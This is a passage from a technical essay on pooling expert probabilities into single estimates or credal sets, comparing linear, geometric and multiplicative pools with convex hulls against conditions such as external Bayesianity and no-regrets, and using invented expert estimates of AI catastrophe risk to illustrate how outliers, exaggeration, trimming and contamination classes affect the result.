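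The gap between 25.2% and 30.9% has a simple source. For each expert, let Lᵢ be the sum of pᵢ(ω)λ(ω) over all the possibilities, which measures how strongly she expected the evidence. With λ equal to 4 for catastrophe and 1 for none, L is 1.0036 for the sceptic and 1.6 for the concerned expert. If a linear pool starts with weights αᵢ, updating it gives

U(α₁p₁ + … + αₙpₙ) = β₁U(p₁) + … + βₙU(pₙ), where βᵢ = αᵢLᵢ / (α₁L₁ + … + αₙLₙ).

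So the updated pool is still an average of the updated experts, but with new weights. The weights were equal before the update and are now 38.5% for the sceptic and 61.5% for the concerned expert, who had given the evidence a higher probability. If the experts are averaged after they update instead, each has a weight of 50%.

Elkin and Pettigrew use this formula, which they trace to Howard Raiffa, to defend linear pools. In their example, Daniel and Fang are equally expert, but Daniel thinks that a horse called Sugar probably won yesterday's race, and Fang thinks that she probably lost. They then read in the newspaper that Sugar won. Daniel's record is now better than Fang's, so it seems right that his opinion about today's race should count for more. If so, it is a mistake to reset the weights after the evidence arrives, and 30.9% is the right answer. This is a good reply, but it requires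 whoever runs the pool to remember the weights and revise them with each piece of evidence. They must also choose a date at which the experts counted equally, and a different date would give different weights today.

### How the hull avoids the conflict

The same formula proves that the convex hull is externally Bayesian, which is Stewart and Ojea Quintana's Proposition 3. Updating turns each weighted average in the hull into an average of the updated opinions with different weights, so the result stays inside the hull of the updated opinions. Updating also reaches every point in that hull, because for any desired weights β there are starting weights α that produce them. For example, updating the member at 7.8% gives the 25.2% that the equal-weight average did not produce.

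The conditions can apply to sets only if G returns a set of probabilities rather than a number, and "the pool gives A zero" means that every member of the set gives A zero. Proposition 2 shows that, with these changes, the hull meets both versions of event-by-event dependence, marginalisation, zero preservation and unanimity. The proof uses little more than the fact that the hull's probabilities for an event fill the interval between the experts' lowest and highest probabilities for it, regardless of their probabilities for other events.

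The hull fails the condition in Proposition 4, individualwise Bayesianity. A rule meets this condition if updating a single expert's function before pooling has the same effect as updating the pool afterward. Dietrich and List proved that among rules returning a single function, only multiplicative pools meet it. For example, suppose two experts have identical opinions and one of them learns something. The hull then runs from the old opinion to the new one, whereas updating the pool on the same information would leave only the new opinion.

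A and B are dependent under some averages in the hull, even though every expert considers them independent, so the hull fails independence preservation if the condition is applied to each member. Stewart and Ojea Quintana therefore use a condition that Levi called confirmational irrelevance, which requires only that the range of probabilities for A stay the same after learning B. Proposition 5 shows that the hull preserves confirmational irrelevance. By external Bayesianity, updating the hull on B gives the hull of the experts' updated probabilities. Since no expert's probability for A changes, the range doesn't change either.

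Proposition 6 connects the hull to the theorem about linear pools. Some formulas turn the experts' probabilities for an event into one number and never break the probability rules, whoever the experts are. If there are at least three exclusive possibilities, these formulas are exactly the weighted averages, for the reason that McConway, Lehrer and Wagner gave. The hull is the set of all their results. A geometric pool is not a formula of this kind, and it can fall outside the hull, as it did when two people both gave a dry day 50% and the pool gave it slightly more.

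The plain set of opinions meets every condition that the hull meets, and it also preserves independence in every member (Proposition 7). Stewart and Ojea Quintana prefer the hull for other reasons, but they use this result to show that their case doesn't depend on the hull.

Their second paper extends the comparison to other kinds of learning. Richard Jeffrey pointed out that people often learn without becoming certain of anything, as when a coat seen by candlelight looks blue but might be green. The hull commutes with his rule if the experts all change their odds by the same factors. It doesn't if they all adopt the same new probabilities for the coat's colour, because the averages inside the hull would then need one set of new weights for "blue" and another for "green", and no single weighted average of the updated experts supplies both. Another rule, imaging, is meant for supposing that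 something had been otherwise. It moves each possibility's probability to the most similar possibility in which the supposition holds. Linear pools are the only single-function rules that commute with imaging, but they don't commute with Bayesian updating, whereas the hull commutes with both. The paper takes no position on whether anyone has good reason to use Jeffrey's rule or imaging, so these results favour the hull only for people who already want to use those rules.

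### Bets that no member regrets

*Regret Averse Opinion Aggregation* (Elkin, 2021) adds a practical condition that treats probabilities as prices. Someone who gives catastrophe a probability of 20% should be willing to pay up to $20 for a ticket worth $100 if catastrophe happens, and to sell such a ticket for $20 or more. The tickets are a way of measuring opinions, since nobody could collect on a bet about extinction. Suppose the group trades a ticket worth $1 if A happens. If the group buys at price u, the regret of a member with probability pᵢ(A) is the larger of u − pᵢ(A) and zero. If it sells at u, that member's regret is the larger of pᵢ(A) − u and zero. Regret here means the loss the member expects before anyone knows the outcome. The no-regrets condition requires every member to have zero regret both when the group buys at its highest buying price and when it sells at its lowest selling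 price.

A group that uses the equal-weight average would buy or sell the $100 ticket at $10.06. If it buys, the sceptic, who thinks the ticket is worth 12 cents, expects a loss of $9.94. If it sells, the concerned expert expects to lose the same amount. A group that uses a credal set takes its buying price from the lower probability and its selling price from the upper one, so it buys at 12 cents or less and sells at $20 or more, and neither expert expects a loss on either trade.

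Buyers' regret may matter more than sellers', but Elkin shows that requiring only that nobody regret buying doesn't help the linear pool. If the experts all disagree, the group's price has to equal the lowest expert's, so that expert gets all the weight. In the example, the group would trade at 12 cents, and the concerned expert's regret at selling would double to $19.88.

Elkin gives the example of a couple looking at a used car priced at $10,000. One thinks it is worth the price and the other thinks it is worth $6,000. They compromise on $8,000, though the second partner is unhappy about it. Then a neighbour who appraises cars tells them it was worth $6,000 at most. The example depends heavily on that appraisal. If the neighbour had valued the car at $10,000, the reluctant partner's veto would have cost the couple $2,000.

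That points to the weakness of the condition, which by definition counts expected losses from bets the group accepts but not expected gains from bets it declines. Suppose someone offers the group the $100 ticket for $5. The concerned expert expects a gain of $15, but the group declines because $5 is above its buying price. Elkin replies that this is a different kind of regret, because people regret declining a bet only once they know the outcome. But the concerned expert can calculate the missed $15 beforehand, just as the sceptic can calculate an expected loss. The condition therefore favours doing nothing, and a group that would buy only at $0 and sell only at $100 would satisfy it perfectly.

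There is some evidence that individuals dislike bad deals in the way the condition assumes. Elkin cites an experiment by Weaver and Frederick in which people were told that a box of sweets cost $4 at a local cinema. They wanted $2.88 on average to give up a box, but would pay only $1.54 to get one. Elkin leaves open whether groups behave the same way.

The table below combines these results. Its entries for averages hold when at least two experts have some weight and there are enough possibilities for the theorems to apply.

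| Condition | Linear | Geometric | Multiplicative | Convex hull | Plain set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Event-by-event dependence | Yes | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Marginalisation | Yes | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Zero preservation | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Unanimity | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| External Bayesianity | No | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Individualwise Bayesianity | No | No | Yes | No | No |
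| Independence, in every member | No | No | No | No | Yes |
| Irrelevance, for the pool as a whole | No | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| No regrets | No | No | No | Yes | Yes |

Geometric and multiplicative pools satisfy zero preservation fairly trivially, because their definitions usually exclude experts who give any possibility a probability of zero. Without that exclusion, every possibility could get a zero from at least one expert, and the pooled values would all be zero and couldn't be rescaled to sum to one.

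### Whether anything has been aggregated

A rule that only lists the experts' opinions has the best column in the table, which is a reason to be suspicious of the table. External Bayesianity is hard for an average to meet because averaging mixes the opinions, and the mixture then changes with evidence differently from the opinions in it. A list meets the condition easily, because updating each opinion and then listing them is the same procedure as listing them and then updating each one. A list also easily meets event-by-event dependence. Stewart and Ojea Quintana say that what makes the conditions attractive doesn't depend on whether the pool is one function or many. That may be true, but the conditions can still stop distinguishing good rules from empty ones when the pool is a set.

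The hull does contain mixtures, but it passes only because it contains all of them. Suppose the organisers of a panel adopt a set but require each expert's weight to stay between 10% and 90%, so that neither expert can be ignored or decide everything. The running example then gives an interval from 2.1% to 18.0%. After the evidence, pooling first yields 7.9% to 46.8%, while updating first yields 5.4% to 45.0%. The restricted set fails external Bayesianity for the same reason as the average. With two experts, suitable evidence can turn any mixed weighting into any other. Any other fixed restriction on the weights therefore fails too, unless it keeps only the experts' own probabilities or excludes only those. A set can thus avoid the theorems' limits only if its makers do not rank the experts.

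Stewart and Ojea Quintana anticipate the objection that their method doesn't aggregate opinions. They accept this "in a sense", if aggregating means taking some kind of average, but ask what theoretical basis there is for allowing only averages. They say a set still represents the group's opinion, and people can use it to reason and make decisions. This is a fair answer for their own purpose, which is to find common ground before an inquiry. But the objection still holds for someone who asked the panel to settle on a view. The conditions don't help to answer it, because they apply equally to finding common ground and to settling on a view.

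Stewart and Ojea Quintana also claim to remove a tension that Dietrich and List identified in *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling*. Dietrich and List hold that linear pools can be justified procedurally, as a fair representation of the members, but not epistemically, as a proper response to evidence. Geometric and multiplicative pools can be justified epistemically, and which of the two is appropriate depends on what information the experts have. The hull seems to have both justifications, because it meets both event-by-event dependence, the mark of fairness, and external Bayesianity, the mark of respect for evidence. But Stewart and Ojea Quintana find it "rather opaque" how the first condition captures fairness, and think the link between the second and respect for evidence needs more explanation. If the conditions are doubtful marks of fairness and respect for evidence, then meeting them is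 weaker support for the claim that the hull has both justifications.

### Evidence that only one expert has

The hull is not individualwise Bayesian, which matters when experts know different things. Suppose only the concerned expert sees the evidence that quadruples the odds. The set then runs from 0.12% to 50%. If the whole group had seen it, the set would run from 0.48% to 50%. Dietrich and List think the result should be the same whether a member learns something before the pooling or the group learns it afterwards.

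Stewart and Ojea Quintana reply that it should make a difference for a consensus, because evidence that only one member has seen is not yet shared, and it would be wrong to impose it on the rest. If she shows it to the others and they accept it, everyone updates and the lower bound rises to 0.48%. This defence is sound if the set is meant to record agreement, and it has a practical benefit, since it gives the concerned expert a reason to publish.

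Meeting the conditions in the table doesn't help an outsider who wants to learn as much as possible from the panel. Elkin and Pettigrew repeat David Christensen's example of a doctor who is 97% confident about the dose of a drug and then learns that an equally qualified colleague is 96% confident of the same dose. Christensen's intuition is that the first doctor should become more than 97% confident. The case for this is stronger if the two doctors relied on different tests. A multiplicative pool with a neutral calibrating function gives 99.9%. The hull runs from 96% to 97%, and neither it nor the plain set can contain a number outside the experts' range. Meeting the conditions therefore prevents a set from expressing the higher confidence that a sensible reader of two independent reports would have.

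An outsider could instead treat each expert's report as evidence and update on it, as one would on a thermometer reading. This usually requires a full model of how the experts formed their opinions, which few people could write down. *Support for Geometric Pooling*, by Baccelli and Stewart, describes restrictive conditions under which the calculation becomes tractable because it gives the same results as geometric pooling. Rush Stewart also co-wrote the defence of the hull. The two papers are compatible, since the defence of the hull concerns consensus and this one concerns learning from reports, but together they suggest that no single rule serves both purposes.

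### More experts, wider set

In *The aggregation of imprecise probabilities*, Robert Nau considers experts whose opinions are sets of probabilities, and objects to pooling them by including every probability that any expert allows. The pooled set can only grow as more experts join, and it comes to reflect the least informative opinions, whereas one would expect a larger panel to make greater precision at least possible. Nau also objects that the method cannot give better-informed experts more weight. Keeping only the probabilities that all the experts allow is no better, because that set can only shrink as experts join, and it is empty if they contradict each other.

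Stewart and Ojea Quintana acknowledge that similar complaints apply to the hull of precise opinions. If a hundred more experts joined the sceptic and the concerned expert, and all the new experts said 2%, the bounds would still be 0.12% and 20%, although most people would think they had learned something from the hundred opinions. The equal-weight average would be about 2.2%.

They reply that one should expect wider disagreement when looking for common ground, because the more people one asks, the less they all share. They think inquiry should reduce uncertainty, since Bayes' rule explains why new information justifies a more precise opinion, but nothing similar explains why merely collecting opinions would. On weighting the experts, they say that a group usually doesn't seek consensus with a member it considers badly informed. An outsider who trusts some experts more than others should take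 that into account when treating their reports as evidence, and a modest expert can moderate her own probabilities before they are pooled.

The distinction between agreeing and learning is sound, and it answers Nau on consensus. But a minister who receives only the hull of 102 opinions cannot tell that 100 of them were the same. To learn from the panel, the minister would also need the individual answers and some view about who is reliable. The plain set doesn't show the repetition either, because it contains 2% only once.

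Inquiry also narrows the set only in general and in the long run. The authors note that new evidence can sometimes widen it, an effect known as dilation. In the worked example, the interval widened even without dilation, from about 20 percentage points to about 50, after a single piece of shared evidence that both experts interpreted in the same way.

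## Should the set include compromises that no expert holds?

The convex hull adds averages to the plain set of opinions. One such average is 8%, which gives the concerned expert about 40% of the weight and which neither expert in the running example believes. The plain set also does slightly better on the pooling conditions, so anyone who prefers the hull needs a good reason for adding the averages.

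### Levi's case for the averages

Levi gave such a reason in *The Enterprise of Knowledge* (1980). He thought people who suspend judgment between two opinions should leave open every way of resolving the conflict. In a passage that Stewart and Ojea Quintana quote, he wrote that weighted averages have "all the earmarks of potential resolutions of the conflict". If the sceptic and the concerned expert rule out everything except 0.12% and 20%, they agree in advance, without evidence, that one of them is exactly right.

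This argument is in tension with Levi's own idea of common ground. A consensus is supposed to keep what the parties share, and both experts seem to share a rejection of 8%. Stewart and Ojea Quintana raise this objection and answer that the hull is the weaker position because it rules out less. But a set that also contained 40% would be weaker still, so weakness alone can't justify choosing the hull. A better answer is that an expert who rejects 8% because she is confident in 20% loses her reason for rejecting it once she suspends that confidence. She has no similar reason to reconsider 40%, which is further from the sceptic's view than her own.

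It is also unclear why the possible resolutions should all be arithmetic averages, since a geometric pool is also a compromise and can fall outside the hull. Elkin and Pettigrew give a partial answer using Pettigrew's theorem about accuracy. The theorem counts against any function outside the hull, because every expert would expect some alternative to be more accurate. They acknowledge that it is less clearly a reason to include the whole hull, since no function in the plain set has this fault either.

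### Dependence that no expert believes in

Averaging can make two events dependent when every expert thinks they are independent. *Some Problems for Convex Bayesians* (Kyburg and Pittarelli 2013, originally 1992) shows this with two tosses of a biased coin. The same numbers can describe two safeguards on an AI system. Suppose one expert gives each safeguard a 10% chance of failing, the other gives each a 50% chance, and both think the failures are independent.

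| | First fails | Second fails | Both fail | Second fails, given that the first did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimist | 10% | 10% | 1% | 10% |
| Pessimist | 50% | 50% | 25% | 50% |
| Equal average | 30% | 30% | 13% | 43% |
| Independent opinion at 30% | 30% | 30% | 9% | 30% |

The average gives each failure a probability of 0.3, so independence would require 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09 for both. But averaging 0.01 and 0.25 gives 0.13. In general, suppose the first expert has weight w and gives the two events probabilities a₁ and b₁, while the second gives them a₂ and b₂. The average's probability for both events then differs from the product of its separate probabilities by

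w(1 − w)(a₁ − a₂)(b₁ − b₂).

In this example, the difference is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.04. It is zero only if one expert has all the weight or the two experts agree on the probability of at least one of the events.

The 43% is reasonable for someone who doesn't know which expert to believe. The first safeguard's failure is evidence that the pessimist is right, so it should make that person more worried about the second. But the 43% contradicts the experts' shared judgment that the safeguards fail independently, and they may have good grounds for that judgment. Kyburg and Pittarelli point out that judgments of independence often come from knowledge of causes, as they would if the safeguards shared no parts. They accept that losing independence does no harm when the independence was only an accident of the experts' numbers. Lehrer and Wagner thought the loss was harmless more generally,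 because people rarely care about the new dependencies. That is hard to accept here, because the new dependency raises the probability that the whole system fails from 9% to 13%.

*Sets of Probability Distributions and Independence*, which gives a similar example from Richard Jeffrey, notes that this problem is already explicit in Levi's early work. The problem is less serious than it looks, because the hull preserves confirmational irrelevance. After the first safeguard fails, the range for the second failure stays at 10% to 50%, even though the member of the set at 30% rises to 43%. Someone who uses only the range therefore learns nothing about the second safeguard from the first one's failure, which both experts think is right.

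This defence works less well for Levi than for others because he held that any member of the set is permissible for making decisions. Someone may therefore choose a policy using the member that gives a double failure a 13% probability. *On a notion of independence proposed by Teddy Seidenfeld* (2021) describes Seidenfeld, a statistician and philosopher, as still using such an example against the "indiscriminate assumption of convexity".

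### Dice, bets and second choices

Kyburg and Pittarelli have other objections to the hull. Suppose you know that a manufacturer has biased a die in one of two ways. Either a one has probability 1/12 and a two has 3/12, or the reverse. The other faces have 1/6 each. The hull includes the equal average of these possibilities, which is a fair die, even though you know the die is biased. They accept that any odds between the extremes are reasonable for a single bet, but object that only one extreme will break even over a long series. Their concession about single bets matters for AI risk because nobody will observe a long series of existential catastrophes.

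They also argue that someone who bets according to an average can expect to lose money. Their bettor thinks that a coin's chance of heads is somewhere between 0.1 and 0.5 and that the tosses are independent. She sets her prices by averaging the two ends, which gives two heads 13% and heads followed by tails 17%. An opponent sells her a ticket for $13 that pays $100 on two heads, and buys one from her for $25.50 that pays $150 on heads followed by tails. Both prices are fair by her average. But if the coin's chance of heads is p, the opponent's expected gain in dollars is

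−250p² + 150p − 12.50.

This is $10 when p is 0.3, and it is positive for every p between 0.1 and 0.5. It is zero at 0.1 and 0.5, so the argument is much weaker for a panel of two experts who hold those opinions, because neither expects a loss. No other set of bets would change this. If the bets are fair according to a weighted average of the experts' opinions, the experts' expected gains, weighted in the same way, add up to zero, so they cannot all be negative. The argument works against the bettor only because she also takes seriously coins with chances between 0.1 and 0.5, and the corresponding opinions about two tosses lie outside the hull of the opinions at the two ends.

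In an example from Elkin and Pettigrew, Bill and Sue average their opinions about a coin and the weather, which they both consider independent, and a bookmaker then takes $52.50 from them whatever happens. This happens because they price two of their four bets using the averaged probabilities of the combined outcomes, and the other two by multiplying the averaged probabilities of the separate events. Using either method throughout would have avoided the certain loss. So the example shows that people who average can't also keep treating the events as independent, not that the average is incoherent.

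Kyburg and Pittarelli's objection about decisions is harder to dismiss. On Levi's test, an option is E-admissible if it has the best expected value under at least one member of the set. In their three-option example, the first expert's favourite has an expected value of 4.38 according to that expert, and the second expert's favourite has 3.13 according to the second. Neither expert would choose the third option, which has 3.56 according to the first and 2.94 according to the second. Under the equal average, however, it has 3.25 and beats both favourites, so it is E-admissible with the hull but not with the plain set. They call this unnecessary indecisiveness, but on these values the third option is each expert's second choice, and a committee might be glad to have it on the list.

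Another of Kyburg and Pittarelli's complaints applies to both sets. In their example, a man asks two professors whether Richard Nixon lives in New Jersey or California. He also asks whether Nixon is an extraterrestrial, so that he will know whom to ignore, and one professor is certain that Nixon is. If the man pools only the answers about Nixon's home, he loses this warning. Kyburg and Pittarelli treat the example as a reason not to want marginalisation, but the plain set satisfies that condition too.

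### Experts who also disagree about values

Experts on AI may differ in what they want as well as in what they expect. In 1989 Seidenfeld, Joseph Kadane and Mark Schervish proved a result about two people who each maximise expected utility but differ in both their probabilities and their utilities. A precise compromise between them, which uses a single probability function and a single utility function, can preserve every strict preference they share only by adopting one person's position.

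Elkin and Pettigrew illustrate the problem with a film called *Ocean*. Jasper thinks there is a 3/4 chance that it is a nature documentary and a 1/4 chance that it is about a casino heist. Kamal's probabilities are the reverse. Jasper likes documentaries and Kamal likes heist films, and each would get a utility of 3 from the kind he likes and −5 from the other. Both expect a utility of 3/4 × 3 − 1/4 × 5 = 1 from going and zero from staying at home, so both want to go. But their averaged probability for each kind of film is 1/2. With that probability, going has an expected utility of −1 by Jasper's tastes, by Kamal's, or by any average of them.

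Some algebra shows why other compromises don't help. To preserve the shared preferences, the group has to value getting outcome x in state s at

a·p₁(s)u₁(x) + b·p₂(s)u₂(x),

where p₁ and p₂ are the two people's probabilities, u₁ and u₂ are their utilities, and a and b are fixed weights. This makes each person's tastes count for more in the states which that person thinks likely. With equal weights, Jasper's tastes get three quarters of the influence if *Ocean* is a documentary, and Kamal's get three quarters if it is about a heist. A single utility function can't do that, because it has to weigh their tastes the same way in every state. In *Shared Preferences and State-Dependent Utilities*, the same three researchers allowed utilities to vary with the state and found that the conditions for a compromise were still very restrictive.

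The theorem gives no reason to prefer the plain set of expert probabilities to its convex hull, though it is sometimes used against the hull. If the experts share the same values, every average of their probabilities respects their shared preferences, because its expected utilities are averages of theirs. If their values differ, Elkin and Pettigrew report that both sets can fail to respect those preferences. Keeping each expert's probabilities paired with that expert's own utilities, and adding no averages of these pairs, avoids this failure.

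In *Pareto unanimity and consensus*, first published in 1990, Levi (2012) replied by rejecting the Pareto condition, which requires a compromise to preserve all shared preferences. A later paper, *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle* (2016), also objects to the condition, because it applies even when people agree on a choice for different reasons. Jasper and Kamal want to see *Ocean* only because each thinks the other is probably wrong about it. Similarly, one expert might support licences for large AI projects to prevent a catastrophe, while another expects no catastrophe and wants to keep the technology from a foreign rival. A ministry can truthfully report that both support licences. But if the ministry first adopts a compromise about the facts that undermines their reasons, it is hard to see why their agreement should bind it, so Levi seems to be right on this point.

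### Is 8% a live opinion?

If expert estimates do cluster near zero and near 20%, which the published surveys don't establish, then nobody holds 8%. The hull still gives 8% the same status as the experts' own numbers. This is misleading in a summary for a journalist, because readers will assume that some experts believe 8%. Including it makes more sense at the start of an inquiry, because someone who can't decide between an account of AI that implies 0.12% and another that implies 20% might well settle on 8%, even if she has never met anyone who believed it.

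But the 8% average in the hull changes with evidence that both experts consider irrelevant. Suppose they also disagree about whether an AI company will be worth $10 trillion by 2030. The sceptic says 5% and the concerned expert says 50% (invented numbers), and both think the answer has no bearing on catastrophe. If the company reaches that value, the 8% average rises to about 17%, because the concerned expert now looks better informed. A moderate who agreed that the company's value was irrelevant would stay at 8%. That moderate's opinion isn't in the hull, so adding every average to the set still leaves out what may be the most natural opinion between the two experts.

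Kyburg and Pittarelli instead allow sets of any shape. A group's set could then include every probability of catastrophe from 0.12% to 20%, while every opinion in it respects the independence that the experts agree on. The intermediate opinions would not be mixtures of the experts' opinions, so they would fall outside the hull. The drawback is that for each of them there is some other opinion that both experts expect to be more accurate. A group has to decide whether avoiding this drawback matters more to it than preserving the agreed independence.

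### When the difference matters

For many uses of a credal set, adding averages of the experts' opinions doesn't change the result. A policy's expected value under an average is the average of its expected values under the experts' own opinions, so it always falls within their range. As Stewart and Ojea Quintana note, some decision rules give the same results for certain convex and non-convex sets, so this dispute doesn't matter to people who use those rules. The table compares the plain set and the hull, assuming that the experts have the same values.

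| Question asked of the set | Do the two sets always agree? |
|---|---|
| What are the lowest and highest probabilities of an event? | Yes |
| What are they after everyone updates on shared evidence? | Yes |
| What is the worst expected value of a policy? | Yes |
| Does every member prefer one policy to another? | Yes |
| Which of two policies is best under some member? | Yes |
| Which of three or more policies is best under some member? | No |
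| Does every member treat two events as independent? | No |
| Does any member give catastrophe a probability of 8%? | No |

With only two policies, one that is worse according to every expert is also worse according to every average of their probabilities. With three or more, a middling policy can be best under an average even though each expert prefers a different rival to it, as in Kyburg and Pittarelli's example. A ministry choosing between a licensing scheme and doing nothing can therefore ignore the dispute over whether to include compromises. If it adds a weaker scheme to the list, it may have to decide whether 8% belongs in the set.

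## How much can one extreme expert change the set?

One expert's answer can determine the lower or upper bound of a credal set, however many others disagree. This is true whether or not the set includes compromises between experts' answers, such as 8%.

Suppose ten experts put the probability of an AI catastrophe at 0.1%, 0.5%, 1%, 2%, 3%, 5%, 5%, 10%, 15% and 20%. An eleventh expert then joins and says either 99% or one in a million. (All of these people are invented.)

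| | Ten experts | Eleventh says 99% | Eleventh says 0.0001% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower and upper probability | 0.1% to 20% | 0.1% to 99% | 0.0001% to 20% |
| Mean | 6.2% | 14.6% | 5.6% |
| Median | 4% | 5% | 3% |

The answer of 99% raises the upper bound almost fivefold and more than doubles the mean, but the median rises by only one point. *Reliable Uncertain Evidence Modeling in Bayesian Networks by Credal Networks* (Marchetti and Antonucci, 2018) describes the limiting case, in which one source gives an event a probability close to zero, another gives it a probability close to one, and all the others agree on a value in between. Even if a thousand sources agree on that middle value, the hull covers almost everything from 0 to 1, which is the range someone who knew nothing would give. Public statements of p(doom) already give a hull this wide.

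A new expert is less likely to change the bounds of a larger panel. If experts join at random from one population and no two give the same answer, the chance that the next one sets a new bound after n answers is 2/(n + 1). That is 18% after ten answers and 2% after a hundred. But experts rarely join at random, and an organiser who wants a wide interval can get one by inviting a single extreme expert. A bound may also come from a mistake, such as the typing error that one sceptic corrected in the adversarial collaboration.

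### Why a high answer matters more than a low one

If a catastrophe would cost $100 trillion, an expert who gives it probability p expects a loss of p × $100 trillion. The ten experts' expected losses run from $100 billion to $20 trillion. Adding the expert at 99% raises the highest expected loss to $99 trillion. Adding the expert at one in a million lowers the smallest to $100 million but leaves the highest at $20 trillion, so anyone preparing for the worst case would do nothing differently.

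The mean is also easier to raise than to lower. A newcomer who says x moves the mean m of n experts by (x − m)/(n + 1). Here the newcomer at 99% adds $8.4 trillion to the average expected loss, while a newcomer who says zero would reduce it by the most possible, $0.56 trillion. This is only because the panel's answers are near zero. If most experts had said 95%, a sceptic would have the larger effect.

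A low estimate can still matter if a ministry adopts a policy only when it is worthwhile under every probability in the set. Suppose a $50 billion policy would remove the risk entirely. It is worth the money if the probability of catastrophe is above 0.05%, so all ten original experts favour it. The newcomer, who puts the probability at one in a million, does not, so the ministry would not adopt it.

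### The incentive to exaggerate

An honest expert in the middle of the panel has no effect on the bounds. If one of the two experts at 5% wants a larger safety budget, she can say 99% instead and set the upper bound. The same lie would raise the mean of the ten answers from 6.2% to 15.6% but leave the median at 4%, because her honest answer was already above it.

With a credal set, a sceptic who suspects exaggeration can reduce the lower bound but can't bring the upper bound back down. If both sides exaggerate, the interval ends up near 0% to 100%. Averaging isn't much better, because even if the other nine experts all retaliated by answering 0%, the mean would be 9.9%, still above the honest figure.

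The usual defence against lying is to pay forecasters for accuracy. Under the quadratic scoring rule, a forecaster's penalty is the squared difference between her stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Someone who believes p but states q raises her expected penalty by (p − q)², so saying 99% while believing 5% raises it by 0.88 out of a possible 1. *Truthful Elicitation of Imprecise Forecasts* (2025) considers how to generalise such rules to forecasts that are sets of probabilities. These rules help little with forecasts of a catastrophe by 2100, because most of the experts will be dead before anyone could score them, and extinction would leave nobody to pay.

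### Trimming the ends

The simplest remedy is to drop the k lowest and k highest answers. If p₍₁₎ is the lowest of n answers and p₍ₙ₎ the highest, the trimmed interval runs from p₍ₖ₊₁₎ to p₍ₙ₋ₖ₎. With k = 1, the original panel's interval is 0.5% to 15%, and adding the expert at 99% changes it only to 0.5% to 20%. A quantile range instead drops a fixed proportion of the answers from each end. The middle half of the answers runs from about 1.3% to 8.8% without the added expert and from 1.5% to 12.5% with them.

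Trimming by rank protects the set against up to k exaggerators at each end, but not against k + 1 exaggerating in the same direction. Trimming by distance can fail with just one exaggerator. A common rule of thumb removes answers more than three standard deviations from the mean. This rule would keep the 99% answer, which raises the standard deviation to 28.7 points and so lies only 2.9 standard deviations from the mean.

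Dropping extreme answers can also leave the credal set empty when the panel answers several questions. Suppose three experts consider extinction, a lesser catastrophe and neither, and each gives a different outcome 98% and the other two 1%. If the organisers drop the highest and lowest answer for each outcome, the only answer left for each is 1%. The three probabilities should add up to 100%, because one of the outcomes has to happen, but they add up to 3%, so no probability function fits them.

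Dropping whole experts avoids this, but then the organisers have to choose which question to rank them on. An expert with an extreme view on extinction may have ordinary views on everything else, and those would be dropped too. The pooled probability of one event would then depend on answers about another, which breaks one of the pooling conditions. The no-regrets condition also fails. A group with an upper probability of 20% would accept $20 for a ticket that pays $100 if there is a catastrophe, and the dropped expert, whose probability was 99%, would expect to lose $79 on the sale.

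### Discounting instead of dropping

An organiser could instead keep the outlying expert but adjust their number. In *Convex Imprecise Previsions*, Pelessoni and Vicig consider an assessor who takes the lowest of several experts' valuations of a gamble, which they call "an already prudential way of pooling". Before taking the lowest, she may shift an expert's valuation by a fixed amount because she distrusts the expert or suspects a bias. The same adjustment works when taking the highest valuation, so an organiser who thinks the newcomer exaggerates by 60 percentage points could cut 99% to 39%.

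The correction applies to a price, not a probability, so its effect almost disappears as the stakes grow. Taking 60 cents off the newcomer's price for a $1 ticket leaves 39 cents, but taking 60 cents off the price for a $100 ticket leaves $98.40. Corrections can also give impossible results, since taking one percentage point off an answer of 0.1% leaves −0.9%. Pelessoni and Vicig don't claim that such adjustments are reasonable, only that people sometimes make them.

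*A Consensual Linear Opinion Pool* (Larson 2012) discounts distant opinions automatically. Each expert repeatedly replaces her opinion with a weighted average of everyone's, giving less weight to opinions further from her own, and Larson proves that they all converge on one opinion. The rule makes sense under quadratic scoring, where an expert expects a distant opinion to score worse than a near one. But it reduces the set to a single number, and an expert loses influence just because her opinion is unusual.

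### Contamination classes

A contamination class starts from a central estimate and allows that it may be partly wrong. Peter Huber introduced the idea in 1964 for data in which most observations follow a known pattern and a small fraction are gross errors. *Robust Bayes and Empirical Bayes Analysis with ε-Contaminated Priors* (Berger and Berliner, 1986) applied it to opinions. There, the central estimate is the probability function a person has stated, and ε is how much error she considers possible in it.

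If the central estimate of catastrophe is m, every member of the class has the form

(1 − ε)m + εq,

where q is the probability given by the contamination. If q can be anything from 0 to 1, the interval runs from (1 − ε)m to (1 − ε)m + ε. With the ten experts' mean of 6.16% and ε = 0.1, it runs from 5.5% to 15.5%. The width is always ε, whatever the experts say.

That interval contains only two of the ten experts, those at 10% and 15%. Including the expert at 0.1% would require an ε of about 98%, which would extend the interval to 98.5%. Although a contamination class is meant to protect against a few bad answers, it can leave out most of the panel. It also violates the unanimity condition. If all ten experts said exactly 5%, the class would still run from 4.5% to 14.5%.

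A class centred on the mean gives little protection against an outlier who has already moved the mean. Adding the expert at 99% raises the mean to 14.6% and shifts the interval to 13.1–23.1%. A class centred on the median shifts much less, from 3.6–13.6% to 4.5–14.5%.

Chen, Berrett and colleagues (2026), in *Bulk-Calibrated Credal Ambiguity Sets*, distinguish Huber's class from its reverse, which fits the problem of a bad panellist better. Huber's class treats the centre as sound and adds something bad to it. The reverse class treats the centre as already contaminated and asks what remains when the bad part comes out. If m = (1 − ε)p + εq, the sound opinion is

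p = (m − εq)/(1 − ε).

Suppose one eleventh of the weight behind the 14.6% mean is unreliable. If q is the probability from that unreliable part and p is the probability from the rest, then p falls from 16.1% to 6.1% as q rises from 0% to 100%. When q is 99%, the eleventh expert's estimate, p is 6.16%, the mean of the original ten experts.

Both versions need a value for ε. Chen and colleagues report that one can read it as the probability that the source of information is unreliable. In their own work they select it using validation data, and they test the method on inventory control, house prices and the classification of online comments. Nobody has validation data for existential catastrophes, so a panel's organisers would have to pick ε by judgment. The choice matters a great deal. The worst-case expected loss is

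(1 − ε) × (average loss) + ε × (largest possible loss).

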